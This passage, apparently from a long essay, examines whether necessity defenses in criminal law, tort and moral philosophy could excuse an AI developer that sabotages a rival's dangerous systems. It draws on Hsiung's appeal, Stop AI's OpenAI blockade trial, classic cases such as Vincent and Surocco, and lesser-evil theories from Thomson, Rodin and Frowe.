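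The same opinion helped Hsiung on the conspiracy charge. Conspiracy requires *specific intent*, a further purpose beyond the act itself. In California, conspirators must intend to break the law, so people who honestly believe that their plan is lawful are not guilty. Hsiung wanted to tell the jury that he had believed, on his lawyers' advice, that necessity made the trespass legal. The trial judge had excluded that evidence and ordered references to necessity removed from the lawyers' opinions, although those references made up most of the text.

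Prosecutors argued that the claims of necessity and mistake contradicted each other, because pleading necessity means admitting a crime and pleading mistake means denying knowledge of it. The appeals court called this logic "flawed." A person can know that trespassing is normally a crime and still believe that the law makes an exception for him.

The court therefore reversed the convictions for conspiracy and for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, and sent those charges back for a possible retrial. It did not decide whether Hsiung's belief was sincere. It upheld the conviction for refusing to leave, which requires no specific intent. Hsiung's preparations had defeated his necessity defense, but they included legal opinions that were evidence of good faith.

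California's attorney general objected that the court's opinion would turn a defendant's own moral code into a defense. "In short, a belief in necessity is now a defense," his office wrote. This somewhat overstates the opinion, which discussed a belief that the act was *legally* justified. A defendant who knows that the law forbids his act but thinks it is right would not qualify. Still, the distinction may be hard to enforce, because activists can find lawyers who agree with them. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (Simpson), which a lawyer wrote for farm owners, predicts that a legal opinion written to reach a desired result will probably undermine a claim of good faith.

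Both sides asked the California Supreme Court to review the case. As of July 17, 2026, it had not decided whether to do so.

The ruling offers a developer limited help. Directors who had a lawyer's opinion that sabotage was lawful could cite it in defense against a California conspiracy charge, but not against charges for crimes that require no specific intent. A federal prosecution would follow federal rules. The directors would also find it harder than Hsiung did to show good faith, because an honest lawyer would have to tell them about the decision in his case.

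### The OpenAI blockade

Wynd Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years. On February 22, 2025, she and other members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on developing advanced AI, went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Another member, Guido Reichstadter, said they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then put a steel chain through the handles of the front door. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* gives the prosecution's account of what followed. The protesters sat in front of the door, and OpenAI called 911. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

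Kaufmyn later said that she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years," KQED reported. That danger is nearer than the ones most climate protesters describe, but courts usually take imminent harm to mean harm within hours or days. The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can hardly have slowed OpenAI's work. Its value lay in the attention it attracted, which would make it indirect civil disobedience as the Ninth Circuit used the term in *Schoon*. That decision doesn't bind California's courts, but the same facts make it hard to show that chaining the door was necessary to prevent extinction.

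The defense wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the danger, and served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater in November 2025. Altman's lawyers fought it, and according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, the court quashed it in December. When the trial began in 2026, Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn hoped to call Altman again if the judge allowed that argument.

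The jury heard Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testify as an expert for the defense. It convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and made her "disappointed in humans."

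Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business interference count over First Amendment issues. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail in August 2026. She was apparently the first person jailed for a protest specifically against AI development, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026).

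It is unclear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. Neither the district attorney's announcement of the verdict nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions an instruction. The Israeli site ynet reports that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors considered the question but not that they were instructed on it. Russell's testimony does not show that they were instructed either, because a judge might admit it for another purpose, such as showing what Kaufmyn believed.

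The verdict is hard to interpret without knowing whether the jurors received California's six-part necessity instruction. If they did, they found at least one part missing even after hearing from a respected scientist. If they did not, the verdict is not evidence of how a jury would treat necessity in an AI case. Kaufmyn was also charged with trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, the offense for which the appeals court had reversed Hsiung's conviction, so her sincere belief might have mattered on that count even without a necessity instruction.

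Russell was an expert witness in another trial that spring, in federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they had broken a promise to keep the company a nonprofit. On April 30, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She had warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI. Russell still told the jury that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, SecurityWeek reported. The case ended on May 18, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026).

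Nobody pleaded necessity in Musk's case, so it is not a precedent for a criminal trial. The jury had to decide about promises and deadlines, which did not require knowing how likely extinction was. In a necessity case, the danger is part of the defense. But a judge who finds that another element of the defense is missing can exclude testimony about the danger, much as in Musk's case, because the jury does not need it.

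### A defendant with the power to stop the danger

Protesters usually have to persuade someone else to act. Schoon needed Congress, the tennis players needed a bank, and Kaufmyn needed OpenAI or the government. A developer can shut down its own model, or disable its own escaped agent on another company's server, without anyone's cooperation. The best argument in *Schoon*, that the act cannot prevent the harm without a decision by others, therefore does not apply to the developer. A rival's model is also not a government policy, which a court would have to treat as lawful and therefore harmless.

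This advantage is greatest when a developer stops its own model, but it can usually do that without committing a crime and so needs no defense. Sabotaging a rival is more like what Ken Ward did, because it directly stops one source of danger while the larger danger may continue from others.

Other reasons for rejecting the protesters' claims apply equally to companies, however powerful. The Pennsylvania and California courts required an imminent peril, the Swiss court required an identifiable victim, and Hsiung's judges thought that a carefully planned act was not a response to an emergency. A company would probably plan more carefully than Hsiung did, so the judges' objection would be at least as strong against it.

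A company's power also increases the harm it has to justify. Kaufmyn blocked the door of a closed office, and her jail term was a week in practice. A company that can stop a rival's project can destroy a great deal of property and may endanger people who depend on the same computers. The protesters also acted in public and mostly waited for the police, whereas a company sabotaging a rival would have strong reasons to hide it. Secrecy does not formally bar the defense, but jurors would wonder why a company trying to prevent a catastrophe had not told anyone.

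Washington's courts might be the most receptive to a developer's necessity defense, because they accept efforts to minimize a harm and take failed lawful efforts seriously. Even there, the defendant must not have caused the threatened harm. Ward and Taylor had no part in building the pipeline or loading the trains, but an AI company would have to explain its role in creating the technology. The jurors would probably have heard of people the company once had arrested for trying to stop it.

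## Who pays for the damage in tort

Even if a jury acquits a developer, the developer might still have to pay for the damage it caused. Judges developed the rules for when it must pay mostly in cases about ships in storms and fires in cities.

### Two boats and two docks

On November 13, 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a sudden storm came up. According to his complaint, he tied their sloop to the dock on Henry Putnam's island, and Putnam's employee untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore and destroyed it, and the family were thrown into the water and hurt. Putnam argued that he would not be liable even if all this was true. The Vermont Supreme Court disagreed in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908). It held that Ploof was not trespassing, because he had to use the dock to save lives, so Putnam had no right to cast him off.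 The court sent the case back without deciding what Putnam owed.

A year after Ploof's storm, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a wind of 50 miles an hour. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each rope as it broke, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court, the dock's owners sued for $1,200 and the jury awarded them $500.

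The shipping company appealed, arguing that its captain had done what any good sailor would do. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), Justice O'Brien of the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that he had, but still made the company pay. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the company would have owed nothing. But the crew had deliberately held the ship there and saved it "at the expense of the dock." O'Brien compared this to taking a cable that was lying on the dock, where the owner could recover its value however good the reason for taking it.

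Justice Lewis dissented, and the majority did not really answer him. He pointed out that on the majority's reasoning the company would have owed nothing if the crew had used stronger ropes from the start, and he did not see why replacing weaker ones should make it liable. He thought people who build docks and rent them to ships take the risk of storms.

*Ploof* and *Vincent* together give the usual American rule on private necessity. The owner may not resist a person who uses the property out of necessity, and that person commits no trespass but must pay for the damage. The law professor Francis Bohlen called this an "incomplete privilege" in 1926. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan 2007) quotes one of Bohlen's examples, in which a railway may not throw a man off a train going at fifty miles an hour, even if he is stealing the ride.

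The American Law Institute adopted the rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Section 197 covers entering land, and section 263 covers using or destroying personal property, which would include most computer equipment. Under both, the act must be reasonable, and it must be necessary, or reasonably seem so, to protect someone or their property from serious harm. According to the Institute's comments, a person may not be allowed to destroy something far more valuable than what he is saving. A developer that destroyed $10 billion of equipment to protect $1 billion of its own would probably have no privilege.

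Section 197 also has an exception that could help a developer a great deal. The person who enters does not have to pay if the owner's own wrongful or negligent conduct caused the danger. O'Brien made a similar reservation in *Vincent*, noting that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had threatened anyone. *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (Christie, 2006) describes another case, in which a bridge's owner destroyed a runaway barge while freeing it from the bridge and did not have to pay for the barge.

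A developer would argue that its rival's computers were like the barge. It would have to prove that they were dangerous and, under section 197, that the rival had been careless or had done something wrongful. A rival that had tested its model as thoroughly as everyone else would have a good answer. Section 263, as Christie quotes it, requires payment without mentioning the exception, so the developer might have to persuade a court to extend the exception from land to equipment.

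### A casket thrown overboard and a house blown up

The rule is different when the danger threatens a whole community. Lawyers often trace this to *Mouse's Case*, an early seventeenth-century English decision. A barge was carrying forty-seven passengers from Gravesend to London when a storm nearly sank it. One passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the load, and the casket's owner sued him and lost. The judges held that anyone aboard could do this to save lives. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the casket's owner could sue him, but if the storm alone caused the danger, everyone had to bear his own loss.

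The part about the ferryman is awkward for a leading AI company, which resembles a ferryman who overloads his own barge and then throws a passenger's luggage into the river.

The best-known American case began with a fire in San Francisco on December 24, 1849. John Geary, the city's alcalde, or chief magistrate, had Pascal Surocco's house and store blown up to stop the flames. Surocco was still carrying out his goods and could have saved more if Geary had waited. The fire reached the site within minutes and burned past it. Surocco and his co-owners sued Geary for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500. Chief Justice Murray's 1853 opinion for the California Supreme Court in *Surocco v. Geary* reversed the award, so the owners recovered nothing.

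Murray wrote that otherwise "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin." Surocco's lawyers had asked who was to judge whether the destruction was necessary, much as Lord Coleridge did in *Dudley and Stephens*. Murray answered that the person on the spot has to judge, but must pay if there was no "apparent or actual necessity," and that the necessity "must be clearly shown." He admitted that this would sometimes be hard on owners and hoped the legislature would arrange compensation. A New York City ordinance had done so in 1806, directing the mayor to pay for property destroyed on his orders to stop a fire.

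Sections 196 and 262 of the Restatement apply this rule to land and personal property. Section 196 allows a person to enter land to avert "an imminent public disaster," such as a fire, flood, earthquake or epidemic. Section 262 allows a person to damage equipment or other goods to avoid "a public disaster." It omits the word "imminent," but the Institute applies its comments on section 196 to both sections, so the omission probably makes little difference. Someone who acts properly under these sections doesn't have to pay for the damage.

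The American Law Institute has not finished revising this part of the law. Its Third Restatement of Torts deals with intentional harm to persons, while its *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land* comes from a draft of a new Restatement of property law. Members were still approving drafts in 2025, according to the Institute's *Property*. Judges still use the 1965 sections, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited sections 196 and 197 in 2021.

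### Whether a company can claim public necessity

Private parties can plead public necessity, as officials can. In *American Print Works v. Lawrence*, an 1847 New Jersey Supreme Court case about a great fire in New York, Chief Justice Green wrote that the right to destroy buildings in a fire belongs "to individuals, not to the State." Companies have pleaded it too, as Tire Recyclers did in a 1995 case before the Oregon Court of Appeals.

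The main restriction, set out in the Restatement's comments, is that a private person usually acts unreasonably if he acts on his own after the authorities have taken charge. He may act if no competent official is available, or if the responsible official unreasonably refuses to do anything. The criminal rule on lawful alternatives is similar, and both rules make the defense difficult for a developer whose warning a regulator has read and rejected. The developer would have to show that the rejection was unreasonable, not just wrong.

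Cohan describes *Protectus Alpha*, a case from the 1980s in which a private company badly misjudged an emergency. A ship caught fire at a grain terminal in the Pacific Northwest, and firefighters had nearly put the fire out. Fearing an explosion, the terminal's employees cast the ship off from the dock against the fire chief's orders, which delayed the firefighters by several hours. The engine room then exploded, killing one person, and the fire spread through the ship. The court rejected the terminal's plea of necessity and ordered it to pay for the ship, plus punitive damages.

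Even if a developer does qualify, it's doubtful that it should escape paying. One of Green's reasons for not making the mayor pay in the New York fire case was that the mayor had gained "no advantage not shared in common with his fellow-citizens." A developer that destroys a competitor's equipment gains a great deal that other people don't, perhaps including the competitor's customers. Geary also destroyed a house that would have burned down a few minutes later, so its owners lost little beyond the goods they might have carried out, whereas the competitor's equipment would be in perfect working order.

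According to the UBC Wiki, some writers would excuse individuals from paying for damage in cases of public necessity but make public authorities pay on behalf of the community. The distinction makes sense for a neighbor who pulls down a house to stop a fire and could never afford to replace it. A company that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors is much better able to pay, but unlike a public authority, it can't tax the people it has saved.

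### When officials destroy property

American courts are now debating whether even the government has to pay. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In August 2022 an armed fugitive threw Carlos Pena out of his Los Angeles print shop and barricaded himself inside. After thirteen hours the police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof and windows, then went in and found that the fugitive had already escaped. Pena put his losses at more than $60,000. He agreed that the police had acted reasonably but did not think he should have to pay for the damage.

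In the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), Judge Bennett held that the city owed Pena nothing under the Takings Clause because the clause does not apply when officers destroy property while acting reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety. He relied partly on old fire cases, including an 1879 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that in a fire "every one had the right to destroy real and personal property" if it was necessary. Judge Friedland reached the same result for a different reason. She thought property owners had never had a right to keep out officers making a lawful arrest, so the police had not infringed any right of Pena's.

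Other federal appeals courts disagree about the reasons. The Seventh Circuit exempts everything the government does under its general power to protect the public, while four others reject so broad an exemption. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes how the Seventh Circuit's rule affected Amy Hadley of South Bend, Indiana. Police looking for a man wrongly traced his internet connection to her house, where he had never been, and fired 30 tear gas canisters into it. She said they did at least $16,000 in damage, and her insurance covered only part of it.

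On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, called the matter an "open question" that lower courts should keep working on. She had already said in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024) that the question was important and that the appeals courts were divided on it.

Most people in Pena's position never reach federal court. In *Public Benefit Private Burden*, Warren, Tiezzi and Menjou (2026) found more than 2,700 claims for property damage by police in 222 places from 2015 through 2023. Local governments had denied 60 percent of the claims with known outcomes. The median claim was for $1,260. The three researchers work for the Institute for Justice, which represents Pena and wants governments to pay, but their figures are plausible, and no earlier study had tried to count such claims nationally.

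The Takings Clause restricts governments, so a rival could not use it against a private developer. If the government ordered or carried out the destruction, the rival could argue that the public owed it compensation, though after *Pena* it might well lose. If a developer acts alone and a court accepts public necessity, the rival has no claim against the developer and probably none against the government.

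### Why the captain had to pay

Scholars have argued for more than a century about why the shipowner in *Vincent* had to pay, given that the captain did nothing wrong. Which explanation one accepts matters little for $500 of damage to a dock, but it matters a lot when the act is supposed to benefit everybody.

O'Brien's language suggests unjust enrichment. The company saved its ship by using and damaging someone else's dock, so it should pay for that benefit. But on this theory, the developer would owe very little for an act that saves everyone, because it receives only a tiny share of the benefit. If a $10 billion bill were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would owe $1.25, including the rival's employees.

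Maritime law has a somewhat similar rule called general average. When a crew sacrifices some of the cargo to save a voyage, the owners of the ship and the surviving cargo split the loss. Geary's lawyers suggested that the owners of the houses he had saved could contribute in the same way. But Christie points out that general average requires contributions only for saved property, not for saved lives. Nobody could collect $1.25 from everyone on Earth anyway, although a government could collect something similar from its taxpayers. The theory would clearly require the developer to hand over any special gain, such as the profits from customers who left the damaged rival.

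A second explanation is fairness between the two parties. Neither the shipping company nor the dock's owners had done anything wrong, but only the company's crew had chosen who would suffer the loss. A New Jersey court reasoned this way in 1933. Lightning had set fire to an oil barge, and the owner's workers cut it loose to save the dock and the other boats there. The barge drifted for hours and burned the plaintiffs' docks. The court held the barge's owner liable, and Cohan notes that the court apparently didn't care whether the workers had saved more than they destroyed.

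It seems unfair to make either the developer or the rival bear a $10 billion loss alone for the sake of humanity. The fairest arrangement would be for the public to pay. If the public won't, it seems fairer for the developer to pay than the rival, since the developer picked the target, unless the rival's carelessness caused the danger.

Feinberg argued that the hiker owes the cabin owner because the owner's right survives the emergency. The philosopher Jules Coleman makes the same argument using Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin and takes some from the house of another diabetic, Carla, after checking that he has left her enough. Hal doesn't act wrongly, but he has to pay because he has infringed Carla's right. On this theory the number of beneficiaries is irrelevant. The rival owned its equipment, so the developer owes $10 billion whether it was saving itself or the whole world. The theory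 therefore explains *Vincent* well but suggests that *Surocco* was wrongly decided.

Christie argues that people who destroy property to save lives owe nothing if they were not at fault for the danger, and most of the cases support him. In the 1950s, for example, the House of Lords held that a tanker's owner did not have to pay to clean up oil the ship had discharged to avoid breaking apart and endangering the crew. Christie found that the Restatements cite no case in which a court awarded compensation for property destroyed to save life, and *Vincent* was only about saving a ship.

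Under an older view of ownership, the owner's right never extended to emergencies. *The Stewardship Model of Necessity* (Graziano 2023) describes the medieval idea that landowners had to use their property for the good of the community and give away what they didn't need. If they didn't, the poor could take the surplus, and it would be odd to then make them pay for it. Judge Friedland's reasoning in *Pena* was similar in form, though she was writing only about arrests.

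Christie seems to be right about the cases, but the theory of a continuing right still has a practical advantage. Under it, a defendant cannot avoid paying for the damage by claiming that more people benefited. This matters because a developer who predicts the end of the world can always claim that everyone benefited.

Economists would look at incentives instead. If a captain has to pay for the dock, he will use it only when saving the ship is worth more than the damage, which is when we want him to use it. This works because the captain's employer gets the whole benefit. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $50 billion, including $1 billion to the developer, and the developer can prevent it by destroying $10 billion of other people's equipment. Acting would leave the world $40 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for the equipment would lose $9 billion, so it would do nothing.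 This is the best argument for the rule in *Surocco*, under which the developer would not have to pay.

The argument has limits. A developer that never has to pay will take less care to find out whether the disaster is real, which would make the unilateralist's curse worse. The incentives would be much better if the public compensated the rival for necessary acts and the developer paid for unnecessary ones. If the danger is extinction, the size of the bill hardly matters, because bankruptcy will not deter a company that expects everyone to die.

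### A bill for $10 billion

Suppose a developer destroys $10 billion of a rival's equipment to avert a disaster. The damages the developer owes depend mainly on whom the disaster threatened and whether the developer reasonably believed the destruction was necessary.

| What the court finds | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| Private necessity: it reasonably acted to protect itself or a few others | $10 billion, and probably the rival's other losses from the damage; perhaps nothing if the rival's negligence caused the danger |
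| Public necessity: the disaster was real and the act was reasonable | Nothing |
| It reasonably believed in a public disaster but was mistaken | Nothing under the Restatement; $10 billion under *American Print Works* |
| Its belief was unreasonable | $10 billion and the rival's other losses, possibly with punitive damages |

The conflict over reasonable mistakes is old. Green wrote that a citizen who destroys a building acts "at the peril of being held responsible for an error of judgment." A New York statute protected the mayor by making his decision final, but ordinary citizens had no such protection. The Restatement requires only that they had a reasonable belief, and Murray's phrase "apparent or actual necessity" suggests the same standard. A developer would much prefer the Restatement's rule, because after a successful act of sabotage it may be impossible to tell whether the disaster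 would have happened.

All of these versions require the belief to be reasonable as well as honest. Under the Model Penal Code, a developer whose belief was sincere but unreasonable might be acquitted of intentionally damaging the equipment, but it would still owe the full $10 billion in tort.

The developer might argue that the equipment was worth less than $10 billion, since it would have been worthless after a catastrophe. The same was true of Surocco's house, since the fire was a few minutes away. But if the chance of catastrophe was 25 percent, this argument reduces the value by only a quarter, to $7.5 billion. The argument would also be harder to make if buyers were still paying full price for the same chips that week.

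Even a developer with a good claim of public necessity has to take reasonable care to avoid unnecessary damage. If the developer destroyed $10 billion of equipment when destroying $6 billion would have been enough, it would probably owe at least the other $4 billion.

### What tort law cannot do

A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $4 billion in assets destroys $10 billion of a rival's equipment, the rival can recover at most 40 percent of its loss, and less if there are other creditors. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't deter damage beyond what the developer can pay, since it loses the same $4 billion whether it destroys $10 billion of equipment or $100 billion. Disabling chips worldwide would almost certainly do more damage than any developer could pay for.

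Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the fear of lawsuits discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. He calls for regulation before harm occurs, because society depends on these companies to discover the dangers. A rival that avoids testing its model for fear of creating evidence makes an accident more likely and makes it harder for a developer, or anyone else, to know whether that model is dangerous.

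A judge can order a company not to act, which would be better for the rival than money afterwards. But the rival has to know about the plan in time to ask for the order, and a company planning sabotage would hide it. If the rival's engineers detected the intrusion and cut it off, the rival could in theory be liable, as Putnam was if Ploof's story was true, because an owner may not resist a person acting from real necessity. Applying that rule here would be harsh, because the engineers would see only somebody breaking into their system, whereas Putnam's employee could see the storm.

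The privilege is much weaker when people are hurt. The Restatement's four sections on necessity are about land and goods. Cohan says a person acting from necessity may use reasonable force to get past an owner who blocks the way, but a risk of injuring the people there can make the entry unreasonable. Christie would let people destroy property to save lives without compensating the owner, but thinks a private person may never intentionally kill an innocent person to save others.

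If the rival's equipment was also running hospital systems and 2,000 patients died, their families would have separate claims, and the developer could not count on public necessity to defeat them. At $10 million per death, those claims would total $20 billion, twice the cost of the equipment.

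## The moral theory of choosing the lesser evil

Who should pay for a dock damaged in an emergency depends partly on whether the owner's right still holds in that emergency. Moral philosophers ask whether the victim's right still holds for every kind of harm, including killing.

*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) compares two cases of permissible harm. In the first, a man can save an innocent victim from a villain's attack only by killing the villain. In the second, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs. The villain has lost his right against this harm, so nobody owes him anything, but the bystander still has his right and can expect an apology or some compensation.

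A rescuer with a lesser-evil justification infringes a bystander's right but acts permissibly because he prevents a much greater harm. When lives are at stake, the usual example is a runaway trolley heading toward five people. Most philosophers who think rights limit what people may do for the greater good still believe a passer-by may turn it onto one trapped worker, who threatens nobody and has done nothing to lose his right to life. If the worker had sent the trolley toward the five on purpose, he would be liable to defensive harm, and turning it onto him would be more like shooting an attacker.

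The number of deaths also matters differently for liability and lesser-evil justifications. If fifty villains attack one victim, each of them is liable, so a defender may kill all fifty if he has to. A person with only a lesser-evil justification has to add up the deaths, and may not kill fifty people to save one. Even when the people killed are liable, the total can become too high. Rodin discusses a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which 500 soldiers are holding ten innocent people prisoner. Rodin thinks that each soldier is liable to lethal force, but that killing all 500 to free the prisoners would still be wrong.

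### How large the benefit must be

Few people think that saving five lives always justifies killing one. A surgeon may not kill a healthy young man and use his organs to save five patients, although the numbers are the same as in the trolley case. Frances Kamm (2024) raises a similar problem about a flood or an unmanned missile heading for a large city. Perhaps people may redirect it toward a small country town, even if they may not stop it by killing people in some other way. She treats such cases as a challenge to anyone who believes in a constraint against harming people who threaten no one.

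In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that the worse an act is for the person whose right it infringes, the more good it has to do for others. You may kick a man and bruise his shin if this saves four lives. A surgeon who kills a healthy young man and uses his organs to save five patients also saves four lives on balance, but that is not enough to justify the killing.

A person can have a strong claim against an act that looks minor. If a man has a disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal, his claim against being kicked is as strong as his claim against being killed. In another of Thomson's examples, nobody normally has a claim that she not press her own doorbell, but if pressing it would electrocute a man named Nicholas, he does. Similarly, if a hospital is using an AI model to run equipment that keeps a patient alive, the patient has a very strong claim against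 the developer shutting the model down, even though the developer owns the model.

Thomson also denies that small benefits to many people can add up to a justification. On her High-Threshold Thesis, I may infringe your claim only if the gain to at least one person would be enough on its own to justify doing so. Suppose 100 million people would each lose an hour to an outage of AI services. On Thomson's thesis, I may not kill one person to prevent the outage, because nobody would lose more than an hour. Someone who adds up the hours might conclude that the killing would be right, because together these people would lose more than 11,000 years, or about 160 lifetimes of seventy years.

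The thesis is much harder to accept when lives are at stake on both sides. Saving one person does not justify killing another, so on this view saving billions doesn't either. Thomson suspects that people who find this troubling are really thinking that the one person ought to volunteer. She replies that many people ought to give blood, but nobody may take it from them by force.

Thomson does not discuss AI. If the thesis applied to AI, a developer with no other option would be permitted to wreck a rival's equipment to save one life, but not to kill one patient to save everyone on Earth. That seems too strict, especially since the patient would die in the catastrophe too. The thesis also appears to rule out turning the trolley, and Thomson calls it preliminary and in need of revision.

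Rodin tentatively suggests a more moderate limit. He imagines someone responsible for a sound that irritates millions of people. Adding up their irritation may become a problem only when the total would justify a different *kind* of harm to that person, such as a serious injury. He is writing about people who are liable, but the same limit could apply to lesser evils. It would let us add up deaths, but not hours of inconvenience, to justify a death.

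### Permitted or required

Most philosophers who accept the lesser-evil justification think that the passer-by may turn the trolley but does not have to. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that turning it is ordinarily a duty. She regards these cases as rescues, and holds that we have to rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate someone else's rights. Turning the trolley requires little sacrifice from the passer-by and, if it is permissible, infringes the worker's right without violating it, so neither exception applies.

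Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer reply that the reasons on each side may be only roughly balanced. They compare the case to choosing between a career in corporate law and a career in philosophy. If you are torn between the two, a slightly higher salary at the law firm won't decide the choice, though it would if you were choosing between two otherwise identical law firms. Similarly, the passer-by's reason to save five people may roughly balance the reason not to kill the worker, and adding a sixth person may not decide the choice.

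They suggest, for example, that the passer-by might be permitted to turn the trolley to save three people but required to turn it only to save more than fifteen. Pushing someone in front of the trolley is harder to justify because it uses that person as a means, so it might become permissible at 100 lives and required above 500. Lillehammer's *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023) also defends the option of leaving the trolley alone, and Gordon-Solmon's *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023) returns to the question.

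Their reply is convincing in trolley cases but makes little difference when the danger is extinction. If a developer knew it could save 8 billion people and that 2,000 would die as a side effect, it would save 4 million lives for each one it took. Both sides would presumably say it had to act. This is worrying because any company that wrongly believed it was in this position would think it had a duty to act, and the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that at least one would act.

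Frowe's exception for rescues that require a large sacrifice from the rescuer might apply to the developer's staff. Epoché Magazine's *Self Defense, Necessary Force and the Ethics of Modern Warfare* describes a view on which I may have to break my arm to save you from drowning, but do not have to lose my leg. Similarly, an engineer might have no duty to act if it would mean years in prison, though she would still be permitted to.

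### Resistance and compensation

Philosophers also disagree about whether the victims of a justified act may fight back. In McMahan's example, a pilot in a just war is about to bomb a military target, knowing he will also kill innocent civilians nearby. McMahan thinks if the pilot is justified, he keeps his right not to be attacked, so the civilians may not shoot him down.

Rodin is skeptical. Suppose I am morally required to write a check to Oxfam, and the check overdraws my account. I still owe the bank, which can fairly ask what my duty to Oxfam has to do with the debt. Rodin thinks the civilians can ask the pilot the same thing. On his view the pilot may be liable to defensive force, though the civilians might still be wrong to kill him because so much depends on his mission.

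A hospital technician who blocks a developer's attempt to shut down the hospital's computers would be in a similar position to the civilians. Rodin's view seems better here, because it's hard to believe that a patient's family must stand back while a ventilator stops, even if the developer is right about the danger. But if the technician knew that blocking the shutdown would doom 8 billion people, which she almost never would, then by Rodin's reasoning she should probably allow the shutdown.

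In *Finding Old Puzzles in New Places*, Ferzan (2015) reviews an essay by Adam Hosein on justified attackers and suspects that some of them may not be justified. She asks whether it is permissible to cause a lesser evil when an even smaller one would suffice. A developer that could have warned the hospital an hour earlier would have to answer that question before telling the technician to stand aside.

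Rodin agrees with Feinberg that a person who infringes a right usually owes compensation afterwards. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, argues that there is no such general duty. In one of his cases, a woman whose identical twin is a mass murderer on a killing spree asks a stranger for help after her car breaks down. The stranger has seen the twin on the news and knocks the woman unconscious. He wronged her, because she had done nothing to lose her right not to be attacked, but he wasn't to blame. Spafford thinks it would be unfair to make him bear the whole cost.

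If Spafford is right, a developer that took care but destroyed a rival's harmless model through a reasonable mistake might not owe the rival the full loss. The rival or the public would have to bear the rest. Schauer's *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* points out that even governments compensate people unevenly, usually paying when they take land for a road but typically paying nothing when they override someone's freedom of speech for a compelling reason.

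People accept lesser-evil justifications for damaging property far more readily than for killing, and Rodin thinks this is partly because nobody can compensate the dead. Burning one acre of someone's land to save five acres from a wildfire may be justified, but intentionally killing one innocent person to save five is not.

### Kant's plank

Immanuel Kant denied that an emergency could give someone the right to kill an innocent person. In *The Science of Right* (1797), he discussed a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a plank. *Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (2026) reports that earlier writers on natural law had defended a right to kill in such cases. Kant thought such a right was a contradiction because the man pushed off the plank had attacked no one, and he wrote that "there cannot be a necessity that could make what is wrong lawful."

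Even so, Kant thought the law should not punish the killer. The worst penalty is execution, which is uncertain, while drowning is certain. The threat of execution could not deter him, so he is guilty but exempt from punishment.

Marshall explains in *Life or Death on a Plank* that the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads this as a point about the logic of threats, though readers have often taken it as a remark about what frightened people will do. On Ripstein's reading, the law cannot require virtue and can guide people only by threatening something worse and more certain than the danger they face. When no such threat is available, the law cannot punish, whatever a particular sailor feels.

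Ripstein applies the same reasoning to the hiker in the cabin. He excuses her but does not think she is justified, because a justification would make the owner's control of his property depend on someone else's needs. Marshall finds this implausible. She doubts that any human life could be so independent of other people's needs, and sees no reason the hiker should need an excuse. She also thinks Ripstein's argument supports a different conclusion about the sailor. If the law can give him no reason to act differently, then it does not govern his act, which is different from excusing it.

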